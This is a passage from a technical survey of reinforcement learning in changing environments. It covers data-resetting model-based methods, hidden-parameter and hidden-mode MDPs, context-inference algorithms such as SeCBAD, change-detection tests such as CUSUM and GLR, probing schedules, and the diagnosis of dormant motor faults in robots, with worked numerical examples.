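Robots and vehicles have continuous states, so an algorithm can't count visits to each one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the next state and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. The uncertainty shrinks as similar data accumulate, even when the data come from dynamics that no longer hold, so a model trained on all past data can make quite inaccurate predictions with very little uncertainty.

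Iten and colleagues show that the error has two parts, the usual uncertainty and the drift that has accumulated in the stored data. They limit the drift part by emptying the data store every $p$ episodes or by keeping only the last $p$. Over $M$ episodes with total variation $P$, the regret is at most of order

$$M\sqrt{\gamma_p^3/p} \;+\; \gamma_p\, p^{3/2} P ,$$

up to logarithms, where $\gamma_p$ measures how much there is to learn from $p$ episodes. It is the same trade-off as before, with too little data on the left and stale data on the right. Setting $p$ near $\sqrt{M}$ gives regret of about $(1+P)M^{3/4}$ when $\gamma_p$ grows slowly. This is a weaker rate than the $T^{2/3}$ for finite MDPs, but it covers nonlinear systems with continuous states and actions.

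They tested the idea on simulated control tasks and on a radio-controlled racing car. The car had to turn and park at a target, and at full power the best way to do so was to skid into place. From the 14th episode on, they gradually reduced the maximum throttle until skidding no longer worked. After 30 episodes, the learner that emptied its data store could still park, but the one that kept all its data could not.

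This is good evidence that old data can do harm, but the tests used an easy kind of drift. Maximum power in the simulations fell exponentially towards a floor, so change slowed and the total variation stayed finite. Iten and colleagues leave abrupt shifts and cycles to future work. They also tuned the reset period and window, which an agent in a new environment may not have the chance to do.

Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They varied the body mass of simulated walking robots along a noisy sine wave and, in a separate navigation task, how often the floor made the agent slip. Methods that protect what a neural network has already learned did better than methods that reset some of its parameters to keep it adaptable.

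The two results are compatible. Chua and colleagues reset parts of the network, whereas Iten and colleagues mainly discard data. More importantly, a sine wave returns to values the agent has seen before, so old knowledge becomes useful again, while a throttle that only gets weaker never brings the old dynamics back. Both kinds of drift can have the same total variation $V$, so $V$ does not distinguish between them.

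Both experiments approximated drift with many small jumps at regular intervals, so their environments were formally piecewise-stationary. Chua and colleagues changed the robots' mass once every ten episodes, and Iten and colleagues held the dynamics fixed within each episode. For practical purposes the environments drifted, because each jump was too small to be worth detecting on its own.

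## Hidden parameters, hidden modes and recurring regimes

When a robot's mass rises and falls, its old dynamics recur, and an agent that remembers them can avoid some relearning. The definition of a piecewise-stationary MDP doesn't require regimes to recur, so every regime may be new, and the change-points may follow any schedule fixed in advance. Several related models add assumptions about which regimes are possible or when one replaces another. An agent can sometimes use these assumptions to adapt to a switch within a few steps, but it may never adapt if they are wrong.

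### Hidden parameters and contexts

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, start from tasks that closely resemble one another, such as swinging bats of different weights and lengths. Their hidden-parameter MDP is a family of MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards. The kernel depends on a short vector of numbers $\theta$ that the agent cannot observe:

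$$P(s' \mid s, a, \theta_b), \qquad \theta_b \sim P_\Theta .$$

Here $b$ indexes the tasks and $P_\Theta$ is a prior distribution over the possible parameter values. Each task has its own $\theta_b$, which is drawn from $P_\Theta$ and stays fixed until the task ends. The agent knows when a new task begins. The piecewise-stationary model assumes no prior, and the agent is not told when a switch occurs.

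An agent that knows the family can identify the current MDP instead of relearning it. An MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 separate distributions over next states, and an agent that starts from nothing has to estimate all of them. If the length of the bat is the only unknown, the agent has to estimate just one number, and every swing provides evidence about it.

The agent must first learn how the parameters affect the dynamics. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris model the change in each state variable as a weighted sum of functions. They learn the functions from old tasks and estimate only the weights in a new one. They tested this on the acrobot, a double pendulum that must swing itself upright with a motor at its middle joint. After training on eight combinations of the two segment masses, their agent was close to optimal within five episodes of a new task. An agent that started from a single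 average model of the same training data needed 15. The 16 test combinations included the eight from training, and the rest lay in the same range of masses, so the experiment tested interpolation but did not test other kinds of change, such as a jammed joint.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) extends the term "hidden-parameter MDP" to models in which the parameter has its own transition function and may change during an episode.

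Many papers call the variable that selects the regime a "context", and the family of MDPs a contextual MDP. An observed context becomes part of the state, like the weather report in the ride-hailing example. If the context is hidden, the problem depends heavily on when it can change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, note that most earlier methods let it change only between episodes, including one that Xie, Harrison and Finn published in 2021. In that setting, the agent knows when the context might change but not what it will change to.

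### Hidden modes

An office lift faces a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet periods in between, and the same three patterns return every working day. Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, formalise this as a hidden-mode MDP. It has a finite set of modes, each of which is an MDP on the same states and actions. The agent observes the state $s_t$ but not the mode $m_t$, which follows a Markov chain:

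$$\Pr(m_{t+1} = n \mid m_t = m) = X_{mn}, \qquad \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, m_t = m) = P_m(s' \mid s,a).$$

The agent's actions do not affect the mode. Choi and colleagues expect modes to last for some time and to be far fewer than the states, although the definition requires neither.

Any single run of a hidden-mode MDP is also a run of a piecewise-stationary one. The hidden-mode model adds the probability of a switch at each step and the probability of each mode coming next. It also limits the regimes to a finite list, so a long run has to revisit them.

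In a Markov chain, a switch is equally likely at every step of a mode, however long the mode has lasted. Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, argue that this suits the lift badly, because the controller makes a decision every second or so while a rush lasts for hours. If a rush lasts two hours on average, it has an 8% chance of ending within ten minutes under the Markov chain. Their semi-Markov version can draw the length of each stay in a mode from any distribution. An ordinary hidden-mode MDP can reproduce this by using a separate copy of the mode for each number of steps remaining, but a two-hour rush with one decision per second then needs 7,200 copies.

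### Updating a belief over two modes

An agent that knows the modes and the switching law can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each mode. Hadoux and colleagues give the update as

$$b_{t+1}(n) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{m} b_t(m)\, P_m(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, X_{mn},$$

where $K$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each mode gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the latest transition, and the switching law then moves some of the weight to other modes.

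With two modes and the same chance of a switch in both directions, a single number is enough. Let $b_t$ be the probability that mode 2 is in force at step $t$, and let $h$ be the hazard rate, the probability of a switch per step. If the latest observation has probability $\ell_1$ in mode 1 and $\ell_2$ in mode 2, then

$$p_t = \frac{b_t\, \ell_2}{b_t\, \ell_2 + (1-b_t)\, \ell_1}, \qquad b_{t+1} = (1-h)\,p_t + h\,(1-p_t).$$

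In the earlier two-action problem, let A pay 0.8 on average in mode 1 and 0.3 in mode 2, while B pays 0.5 in both. The hazard rate is 0.01, so a mode lasts 100 steps on average. The agent gives mode 2 a probability of 2% and plays A six times:

| Step | Reward from A | Mode 2 before the reward ($b_t$) | Mode 2 after the reward ($p_t$) | Expected reward from A at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
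| 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.222 | 0.686 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.227 | 0.099 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.296 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.601 | 0.501 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.839 | 0.384 |

After the fifth reward, A is still barely ahead of B, and after the sixth, clearly behind. An agent that restarted with no knowledge would have to relearn B's lead of 0.2, which by the $1/\Delta^2$ rule takes on the order of 25 plays of each action.

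B's rewards carry no information about the mode, because B yields 0.5 in both. While the agent plays B, only the hazard rate changes its belief, moving it back towards one half. After 60 steps of B, the probability of mode 2 falls below 0.6 and A again has the higher expected reward, so the agent returns to A without having seen any evidence of a switch. This agent only compares expected rewards for the next step. One that planned further ahead would return sooner, since playing A while still in mode 2 loses 0.2 once, while discovering a switch back to mode 1 gains 0.3 per step for the rest of the segment. The piecewise-stationary model has no hazard rate from which to compute when to return.

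Because switches occur at a steady rate, dynamic regret grows linearly with $T$ even if the agent knows the modes and the hazard rate. A fairer benchmark for a hidden-mode process is the best policy that knows the kernels and the switching law but not the current mode. A learner can get closer and closer to that benchmark as the same few modes recur.

### Averaging over the modes

Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that keeps no belief at all. Their switching non-stationary MDP is a hidden-mode MDP by another name, with discounted rewards and no end. The agent chooses its actions from the current state alone. For a fixed policy of this kind they derive a value function in closed form,

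$$v = \Big(I - \gamma \sum_{e} \pi(e) P_e\Big)^{-1} \sum_{e} \pi(e)\, r_e ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\pi(e)$ is the long-run share of time spent in mode $e$, and $P_e$ and $r_e$ are the transition matrix and rewards of that mode under the policy. This is the value function of a single MDP that averages all the modes. They also present proofs that temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate values from experience, converges to $v$, and that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, finds the best policy of the averaged MDP.

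The formula doesn't hold in general. The proof assumes that the next state and the next mode are independent given the current state, but both depend on the current mode. Suppose there are two states and two modes with a hazard rate of 0.01. In each mode the next state matches the mode with probability 0.9, and the reward is 1 whenever state and mode match. Since modes last about 100 steps, the two match about 89% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value as Amiri and Magnússon define it is about 8.5, while their formula gives 5. The error in this example grows as the modes last longer, so it is largest for processes that look piecewise-stationary. The formula is correct if the modes differ only in their rewards, or if each step's mode is independent of the last.

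They tested the method on a simulated radio link with four hidden channel conditions, and the estimates came close to the formula's values. The example shows that this agreement depends on the simulation's parameters.

Averaging also loses reward where the formula is correct. In the two-action problem, A averages 0.55 over both modes and B averages 0.5, so the averaging agent always plays A and earns 0.55 per step. An agent that always knew the mode would earn 0.65, and one that tracks a belief about the mode can earn part of the extra 0.1.

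### SeCBAD and what followed

Chen and colleagues let the hidden context switch abruptly at unknown times. Each segment has a context $c$ and a length, drawn from two fixed distributions independently of earlier segments. The context stays constant within a segment, so the model is a piecewise-stationary MDP with a prior over regimes and segment lengths.

| Model | Possible regimes | Time of a change | Signal to the agent |
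|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-stationary MDP | Any | Any schedule fixed in advance | None |
| Hidden-parameter MDP (original) | A family with a prior | Between tasks | Start of a task |
| Context fixed within an episode | A family of contexts | Between episodes | Start of an episode |
| Hidden-mode MDP | A finite list | Any step, by a Markov chain | None |
| Chen and colleagues' model | A family with a prior | After a random number of steps | None |

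Their algorithm, SeCBAD, has to infer what the context is and how long it has been in force. The two questions depend on each other, because the agent should estimate the context only from data collected since the last switch. Let $G_t$ be the age of the current segment and $\tau_{1:t}$ all the data up to step $t$. SeCBAD keeps a probability for every possible age and updates it recursively:

$$p(G_t = i, \tau_{1:t}) = \sum_{k} p(G_{t-1} = k, \tau_{1:t-1})\; p(G_t = i \mid G_{t-1} = k)\; p(\text{new data} \mid \text{segment so far}).$$

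At each step the segment either grows by one or starts again at age 1. The belief about the context is then a mixture over the possible ages,

$$b_t(c) = \sum_i p(c \mid \text{last } i \text{ steps})\; p(G_t = i \mid \tau_{1:t}).$$

Suppose a robot is sure that its target direction has held for 60 steps, and the prior chance of a switch is 1 in 80. The target now turns around. The next reward had a probability of 0.001 under the old context and 0.1 under a fresh context, which could point anywhere. The odds that the old segment is continuing fall from 79 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1. If the reward after that has a probability of 0.5 under the new context and again 0.001 under the old one, the probability that the target turned at that step rises above 99%. The robot then estimates the direction from two steps of data instead of 62.

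In practice, neural networks estimate both the context and the probability of the new data. At test time, SeCBAD uses only the most probable age and passes the resulting belief to the policy along with the state. During training, the simulator also supplied noisy readings of the true context.

In 2022 Chen and colleagues tested SeCBAD on five tasks with simulated four-legged and two-legged robots, whose target direction, speed or position changed abruptly during the episode. SeCBAD scored higher than both VariBAD, which assumes one context per episode, and a network with memory but no explicit model of segments. The memory network and a method that assumed a Markovian context came fairly close to SeCBAD on two tasks where a single transition was enough to reveal the context. On a simulated video-call task with changing network conditions, SeCBAD nearly matched an agent that could observe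 those conditions.

The robot tests are weaker evidence that the method can handle changes in dynamics, because a new target changes only the reward. The test contexts also came from the same distribution as the training contexts. More encouragingly, replacing an accurate prior for segment lengths with a constant switching probability of 1/80 hardly affected performance on the task where this was tried, because the data outweighed the prior.

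*DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) replaced the independent draws with a Markov chain over contexts, so each context helps predict the next. In a small grid world where the goal alternated between two cells, the DynaMITE-RL agent followed the goal, while VariBAD stayed where the first goal had been. The paper's transition formula draws a new state with each new context, which suits a recommender system starting a new session better than a robot whose context changes while it is moving.

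In *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning*, Murillo-González and Liu (2025) removed the need for privileged simulator readings. Their ground robot splits its recent motion data into segments with a Bayesian change-point detector, gives each kind of segment a symbol, and passes the symbol to its dynamics model. It finds the symbols while driving, both in simulation and in the real world.

The most recent of these methods, *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026), learns from recorded behaviour. Feng, Ge and colleagues prove that under certain conditions four consecutive observations are enough to identify the distribution of the hidden context, up to a relabelling. One of the four comes from the step after the one whose context is being identified, so the agent has to predict it during operation. On a simulated four-legged robot with a changing target direction, their planner scored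 285 ± 25, against 267 ± 28 for a comparable planner with DynaMITE-RL's context module. Those ranges overlap, but the lead was larger on a running task with a changing target speed. The contexts in their main comparison changed either once per episode or at every step, so it did not test contexts that stay fixed for random lengths of time, the case for which Chen and colleagues designed SeCBAD.

### Returns, surprises and jumps

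The advantage of hidden modes is clearest when regimes recur. If two regimes alternate 100 times in a million steps, $\sqrt{LT}$ is 10,000, the same as if every regime were new. An agent that has learned both modes only has to identify the current one. A piecewise-stationary learner can also keep old models, but the definition doesn't guarantee that any of them will be useful again. SeCBAD lies between the two. Its networks retain what they learned about the family of contexts, but because it draws each context independently, it can't learn that the evening rush follows the quiet afternoon.

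A regime missing from the list causes the opposite problem. Suppose that in the two-mode example, B's mean rises to 0.9 while A's stays at 0.8, as in switch 2 earlier. As before, playing A gives no sign of the change, but here playing B would not help either. Both known modes give B a mean of 0.5, so only the hazard rate would move the belief, whether 60 plays of B averaged 0.9 or 0.5. An agent that kept a recent average for each action would notice the change within those 60 plays. A belief over known modes therefore needs a test of whether any of them explains the data, which the update above lacks.

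A continuous family is less restrictive because it can represent values between those in the training data. It cannot represent other kinds of change, such as a broken joint when the family varies only the masses.

The original hidden-parameter model fails when the parameter jumps within an episode, because it assumes the parameter is constant and its estimate becomes more certain with every observation. In the two-action example, a constant parameter corresponds to a hazard rate of zero. After 100 successes in a row with A, the agent would then need about 78 failures in a row just to return to its earlier belief. With a hazard rate of 0.01, four failures in a row are enough to make B the better choice, however long the run of successes was.

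Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks. VariBAD trains its context estimate to reconstruct the entire episode, so in an episode with $n$ segments, only about $1/n$ of the steps come from the current context. When they lengthened episodes from 100 to 500 steps while keeping the average segment length fixed, VariBAD's average reward per step fell as the number of segments grew, while SeCBAD's hardly changed.

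### Whether a partially observable MDP makes these models unnecessary

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. It receives observations that depend on the state and must act on a belief about what the state is. A hidden-mode MDP is a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(m,s)$ and whose observation is $s$. A hidden parameter is a hidden state that never changes, and SeCBAD's context is one that changes occasionally. Liang and colleagues note that their own model is as general as a POMDP. It would seem, then, that a good POMDP method, or a neural network with a memory, should cover all these cases without the need for separate models.

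This is correct as a point about representation, but the special structure makes learning much easier. For $M$ modes, $N$ states and $K$ actions, Choi and colleagues count $N^2MK + M^2$ parameters in a hidden-mode MDP and $M^2N^2K$ in the equivalent POMDP. They compared the two on a traffic-control problem in which cars from both directions share one lane and a controller decides which side may go. With eight states, two actions and three traffic patterns, the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters and the POMDP 1,152. Fitting the hidden-mode model took much less computing time, and its accuracy improved faster with more data. It could also handle several hundred states, while the POMDP version did not finish in a reasonable time. The memory network's lower scores in SeCBAD's tests suggest that explicit structure helps with neural networks too.

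Planning benefits less. Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2001), in *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, plan with the hidden-mode model directly instead of converting it. But Hadoux and colleagues point out that exact planning remains PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. They therefore use a planner that simulates possible futures from the current belief. They keep an exact belief over modes and remaining durations, which is feasible because the agent already sees the rest of the state. In their tests, this reached high rewards faster than approximating the belief with samples.

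The stronger reply is that a POMDP needs probabilities that may not exist. It requires the possible regimes, their kernels and the switching law, or at least a prior over all of these. Amiri and Magnússon argue that an agent can't form a belief without them, and add a proposition that no method of inferring the mode beats guessing in the worst case. This proposition is weaker than it sounds, because the modes in its worst case have identical kernels and the agent's history excludes rewards, which leaves nothing from which to infer the mode. Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that the context affects what the agent observes.

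The argument about priors doesn't depend on that proposition. One could turn a piecewise-stationary process into a POMDP by giving its actual schedule a probability of one, but that assumes the schedule is already known. A useful prior has to be based on other information, such as a simulator, earlier tasks or knowledge of office hours. An agent with such a prior can do well on average over the situations the prior covers. A regret bound for the piecewise-stationary model applies to every schedule with a given number of changes, including schedules no one would have thought to put in a prior.

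How much a wrong prior matters depends on which part is wrong. SeCBAD worked about as well with a crude guess at the hazard rate, because informative data soon corrected it. The two-mode agent could not correct its belief about B with any amount of data, because its model had no regime in which B yielded anything other than 0.5.

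## Detecting a switch from the agent's own experience

Detecting a change is simpler than maintaining a belief over known modes. A change detector only tests whether recent data still fit the regime that produced the earlier data, and some detectors need no information about the new regime.

### False alarms and delay

A detector can raise a false alarm or detect a real switch late. Making it more sensitive shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

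In the two-action problem, action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 before switch 1 and 0.3 after it. Suppose the agent always plays A and raises an alarm after three zeros in a row. Before the switch, chance produces such a run about once every 155 steps. After the switch, the alarm takes about 6 steps on average. If the agent waits for six zeros in a row, false alarms occur about once every 19,500 steps, but the average delay rises to 25 steps.

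The right balance between detection delay and false alarms depends on what the agent does after an alarm. In this example, each step of delay loses 0.2 units of reward. If the agent responds to a false alarm by forgetting everything, it must relearn that A is better than B. With a difference of 0.3, this takes on the order of 11 plays of each action and loses about 3 units of reward, roughly the same as 16 steps of delay. In an MDP that takes hundreds of thousands of steps to learn, forgetting everything after a false alarm loses far more reward.

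### CUSUM

Counting zeros in a row wastes information, because a single reward of 1 erases the count. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories, weighs every observation instead. It requires the distribution $f_0$ of the data before the change and the distribution $f_1$ after it. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the agent updates a running score after each observation $x_t$:

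$$S_t = \max\left\{0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right\}.$$

The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. For switch 1, a reward of 0 adds $\ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$ to the score and a reward of 1 subtracts 0.98, so the rewards 0, 0, 1, 0 take it from 0 to 1.25, 2.51, 1.52 and 2.78. Before the switch, each reward lowers the score by 0.53 on average, but the score is reset to zero whenever it would go negative. Without this floor, a long period without a switch would leave a large negative score, which the evidence of a real change would first have to cancel.

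After the switch the score rises on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how strongly one observation from the new distribution counts against the old one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58 .$$

A threshold of $\ln F$ keeps the average time between false alarms at $F$ steps or more. The delay is then roughly the height of the threshold divided by the speed of the climb:

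$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln F}{\mathrm{KL}(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)} .$$

If one false alarm is allowed per 10,000 steps, the threshold is 9.2 and the delay is about 16 steps, so the agent loses about 3.2 units of reward before the alarm. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms must be rare, no test can, to a first approximation, have a shorter worst-case delay than this.

Because of the logarithm, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only 8 steps to the delay. The size of the change affects the delay much more. If A's mean fell from 0.8 to 0.75, the divergence would be about 0.0074 and the delay about 1,250 steps.

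### Tests for unknown regimes

A learning agent rarely knows $f_0$ and almost never knows $f_1$. A wrong guess can disable CUSUM completely. With the scores above, the score would still drift downwards if A's mean fell from 0.8 to 0.6, so CUSUM would detect the fall only by luck. That change is harmless, but CUSUM could also miss one that matters. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) rejects CUSUM for this reason. Besson and colleagues describe a bandit variant that estimates the old mean from an action's first few rewards, then looks for a shift larger than a size that someone still has to choose in advance.

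The generalized likelihood ratio test (GLR) estimates both means from the data. After $n$ rewards, it tries every point $s$ at which the data could be split in two and measures how much better two separate means explain them than a single mean does. For rewards of 0 or 1, the statistic is

$$\max_{1 \le s < n} \Big[ s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s}, \hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n}, \hat\mu_{1:n}) \Big],$$

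where $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the average of rewards $i$ to $j$, and $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ is the divergence between two such rewards with means $p$ and $q$. Suppose A paid 80 times in 100 plays and then 6 times in the next 20. The split after play 100 gives a value of 9.3. With 1,000 earlier plays at the same average it gives 11.4, close to the 11.7 that CUSUM would compute from the same 20 rewards. A long stable segment therefore makes up for most of what the agent did not know about the old regime. The threshold must be somewhat higher than CUSUM's, however, because trying many splits gives chance more opportunities to produce a high value.

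Besson and colleagues chose GLR for their bandit algorithm because it works without a preset minimum size of change. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, since the test has no simple running update. Checking every split after each of 10,000 rewards takes about 50 million comparisons. Cao and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the two halves of a window containing an action's latest rewards. This takes much less computation, but someone has to choose the window length, and a window that is too short will miss small changes.

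Bayesian online change-point detection uses the same recursion over segment ages as SeCBAD, but it predicts each reward from counts of earlier rewards instead of with a neural network. Suppose A has given a reward of 1 in 80 of 100 plays, the hazard rate is 0.01, and after a change every mean from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Three zeros in a row raise the probability of a recent change to about 26%, four to 55%, five to 81% and six to 94%. The agent also learns when the change probably happened, and so which data to keep. It has to assume a hazard rate and a prior over new regimes, and it has to store more and more possible ages unless it drops the improbable ones.

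### What an MDP adds

The tests so far treat rewards within a segment as independent draws. In an MDP, the reward also depends on the state, so ordinary movement between states can look like a change of regime. In the two-state MDP, an agent that takes the good action stays in the low state for about 67 steps before it moves up, with a reward of 0 at each step. The CUSUM test for switch 1 raises an alarm after eight zeros in a row, so it would give a false alarm on most visits to the low state.

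Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, for bandits in which each action has its own state that keeps moving whether or not the agent plays the action. A detector that tracks an action's average reward has to wait for these movements to average out. Their bound on the extra regret from probing and detection therefore grows with the square root of the mixing time, which is how long the slowest action's state takes to become nearly independent of where it started.

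A change in the agent's own policy can also cause false alarms. If the agent in the two-state MDP discovers the good action, its average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 although the environment has not changed. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to an earlier method that monitors the joint distribution of states and rewards.

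Both problems disappear if the agent compares each transition with what the old kernel predicts for that state and action. The CUSUM score then adds $\ln \big(P_1(s' \mid s,a)/P_0(s' \mid s,a)\big)$ at each step. A long stay in the low state no longer counts as evidence unless it is longer than the old kernel makes likely. The delay becomes

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln F}{\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_1(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)},$$

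where $\nu(s,a)$ is the share of steps that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$ after the change. If rewards change too, their divergence enters the sum in the same way.

Even a change in a state that the agent visits constantly can take a long time to detect. Suppose the good action in the two-state MDP becomes ordinary, so that its chance of moving the agent up falls from 0.015 to 0.01, while a different action becomes the good one. The divergence is only about 0.00096 per visit to the low state, and the agent spends half its time there. With one false alarm per million steps, the delay is about 29,000 steps. The agent loses 0.1 units of reward per step during this delay, or about 2,900 in total.

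The detection delay grows in proportion to the average time between visits to the changed state. Suppose the agent visits a state once in 100 steps, and the reward for its usual action there falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The agent still needs about 16 rewards from that state to detect the change, but collecting them takes about 1,600 steps. If another action there gives a reward of 0.5, the total loss is the same 3.2 units as before, because the agent makes the wrong choice only once in 100 steps.

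An undetected change in a rarely visited state can do much more damage if it makes that state worth visiting often, or if one wrong action there is catastrophic. When there are too many states to count visits, an agent can instead monitor the prediction errors of a learned world model, but it still gets these errors only for the states it visits.

### Probing for improvements elsewhere

No test can detect switch 2 while the agent plays only A, because the divergence between A's reward distributions before and after the switch is zero. Each play of B after the switch contributes a divergence of 0.37, because B's mean reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With a false alarm rate of one per 10,000 plays of B, the agent needs about 25 plays of B to detect the switch.

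Suppose the agent plays B on a random fraction $p$ of steps and the switch comes after 10,000 steps. Before the switch each probe loses 0.3, for a total of $0.3 \times 10{,}000\,p = 3{,}000p$. After the switch, 25 probes take $25/p$ steps, and the agent loses about 0.1 on each of these. The total cost is therefore

$$3{,}000\,p + \frac{2.5}{p},$$

which is lowest at $p = \sqrt{2.5/3{,}000} \approx 0.03$.

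| Probing rate $p$ | Cost before the switch | Delay in steps | Cost of the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 9 | 8,300 | 833 | 842 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 2,500 | 250 | 280 |
| 0.03 | 90 | 830 | 83 | 173 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 250 | 25 | 325 |

An agent that never probes loses 0.1 on every step after the switch. Probing at the best rate is therefore better than never probing only if the new segment lasts longer than about 1,730 steps.

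The regret bound of Cao and colleagues has the same form. One term is the probing rate multiplied by the horizon, and another is the number of samples needed for detection divided by the probing rate. But their proof needs far more samples than the rule of thumb. For a jump of 0.4 with two actions and a horizon of 100,000 steps, their formula gives a window of about 1,780 rewards per action, instead of 25. The window is longer because the two distributions are unknown and because the proof guarantees detection with high probability instead of on average. They note that the algorithm can run with shorter windows and that it worked well on real data that violated the proof's assumptions.

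The best constant rate depends on when the switch comes. If it came after a million steps instead of 10,000, the best rate would be ten times lower. Li, Hsieh and colleagues get around this by letting the probing thin out. They try all $K$ actions in turn, and if one such round starts $u$ steps after the last alarm, the next starts at

$$u + \frac{K}{\alpha}\sqrt{u} + \frac{K^2}{4\alpha^2} = \Big(\sqrt{u} + \frac{K}{2\alpha}\Big)^2 ,$$

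where $\alpha$ sets the overall amount of probing. The square root of the elapsed time grows by the same amount from one round to the next, so the gaps keep getting longer.

For switch 2 at time $u$, this schedule loses about $0.3\,\alpha\sqrt{u}$ on probes and $5\sqrt{u}/\alpha$ during the delay. The best $\alpha$ is about 4 for every $u$. For a switch after 10,000 steps, the total loss is about 245, or $\sqrt{2}$ times the loss with the best constant rate. This is a modest increase for a schedule that can be set without knowing when the switch will come. In episodic MDPs, DARLING schedules exploratory episodes to handle switches at unknown times.

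In general, no algorithm can avoid the regret that comes from probing. Besson and colleagues cite a lower bound by Garivier and Moulines. If an algorithm has regret $R$ on some bandit that never changes, its regret is at least a constant times $T/R$ on some bandit with at most two changes. Very low regret on an unchanging bandit therefore means high regret on some changing one. The agent does not have to probe in some special cases, for example if every switch noticeably changes the rewards of all actions, or if rewards can only fall.

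### Dormant changes

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, apply the same idea to machines. They call a change dormant if the agent's current policy produces exactly the same distribution of trajectories before and after it. A sufficient condition is that the change affects only states and actions that the policy never reaches:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s,a) = P_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every } (s,a) \text{ that the policy visits.}$$

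Every term in the denominator of the delay formula is then zero, so the agent cannot detect the switch from passive data, however much it collects. For example, a robot's motor may lose 65% of its strength during a task that never uses it. The fault does no harm until the robot gets a task that needs that motor.

Their agent has to find such a fault before it knows what its next task will be, using a small number of test movements. Each movement in its library excites one particular motor. From a model of the healthy robot and calibration data for a typical fault, the agent predicts the response $\hat x^{\text{healthy}}$ of a working motor and the response $\hat x^{\text{fault}}$ of a weakened one. It then measures how far the observed response $x$ deviates from the healthy prediction in the direction of the fault:

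$$\text{score} = \frac{\big\langle x - \hat x^{\text{healthy}},\; \hat x^{\text{fault}} - \hat x^{\text{healthy}} \big\rangle}{\big\|\hat x^{\text{fault}} - \hat x^{\text{healthy}}\big\|} .$$

The agent sorts the score into a few categories and uses the category to update the probability that each motor, or none, is faulty. It picks the next movement by how much it expects the result to reduce the risk of a wrong decision, relative to the penalty for making that movement. If the category points to a fault, the agent also uses the exact score to estimate how much strength the motor has left.

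Next, the agent scales up its commands to compensate. If it is certain that a motor has 35% of its strength, it multiplies that motor's commands by 2.9, up to the motor's limit. If it gives equal probability to 35% and full strength, it multiplies them by only 1.2. It also calculates a lower bound on performance for each possible task and uses a safe fallback policy if the bound is too low.

They tested the method on six simulated robots with one weakened motor and compared it with seven other ways of choosing probes:

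| Robot | Faults detected | Best competing method | Return | Best competing return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Hopper | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.994 | 0.892 |
| HalfCheetah | 75.0% | 33.5% | 0.987 | 0.969 |
| Walker2d | 73.5% | 77.0% | 0.991 | 0.960 |
| Ant | 55.5% | 32.5% | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Humanoid | 16.5% | 24.0% | 0.992 | 0.993 |

Nguyen and Huynh's method detected clearly more faults on two of the six robots and fewer on two others, but it earned the highest return on four. On Walker2d it earned a higher return despite detecting slightly fewer faults, probably because estimating the remaining strength well matters as much as detecting the fault. In further simulations, its advantage was largest for severe faults and vanished for mild ones, whose effects were hard to separate from noise.

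The detection rates fall as the number of motors rises. In their standard versions, these robots have 2, 3, 6, 6, 8 and 17 motors, in the order of the table, and a few probes can cover two motors much better than seventeen. The method assumes that at most one motor has changed and that each test movement begins from a prescribed starting position. A robot would therefore have to interrupt its work to run the tests, and a fault outside the library could go unnoticed.

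### When normal operation is enough

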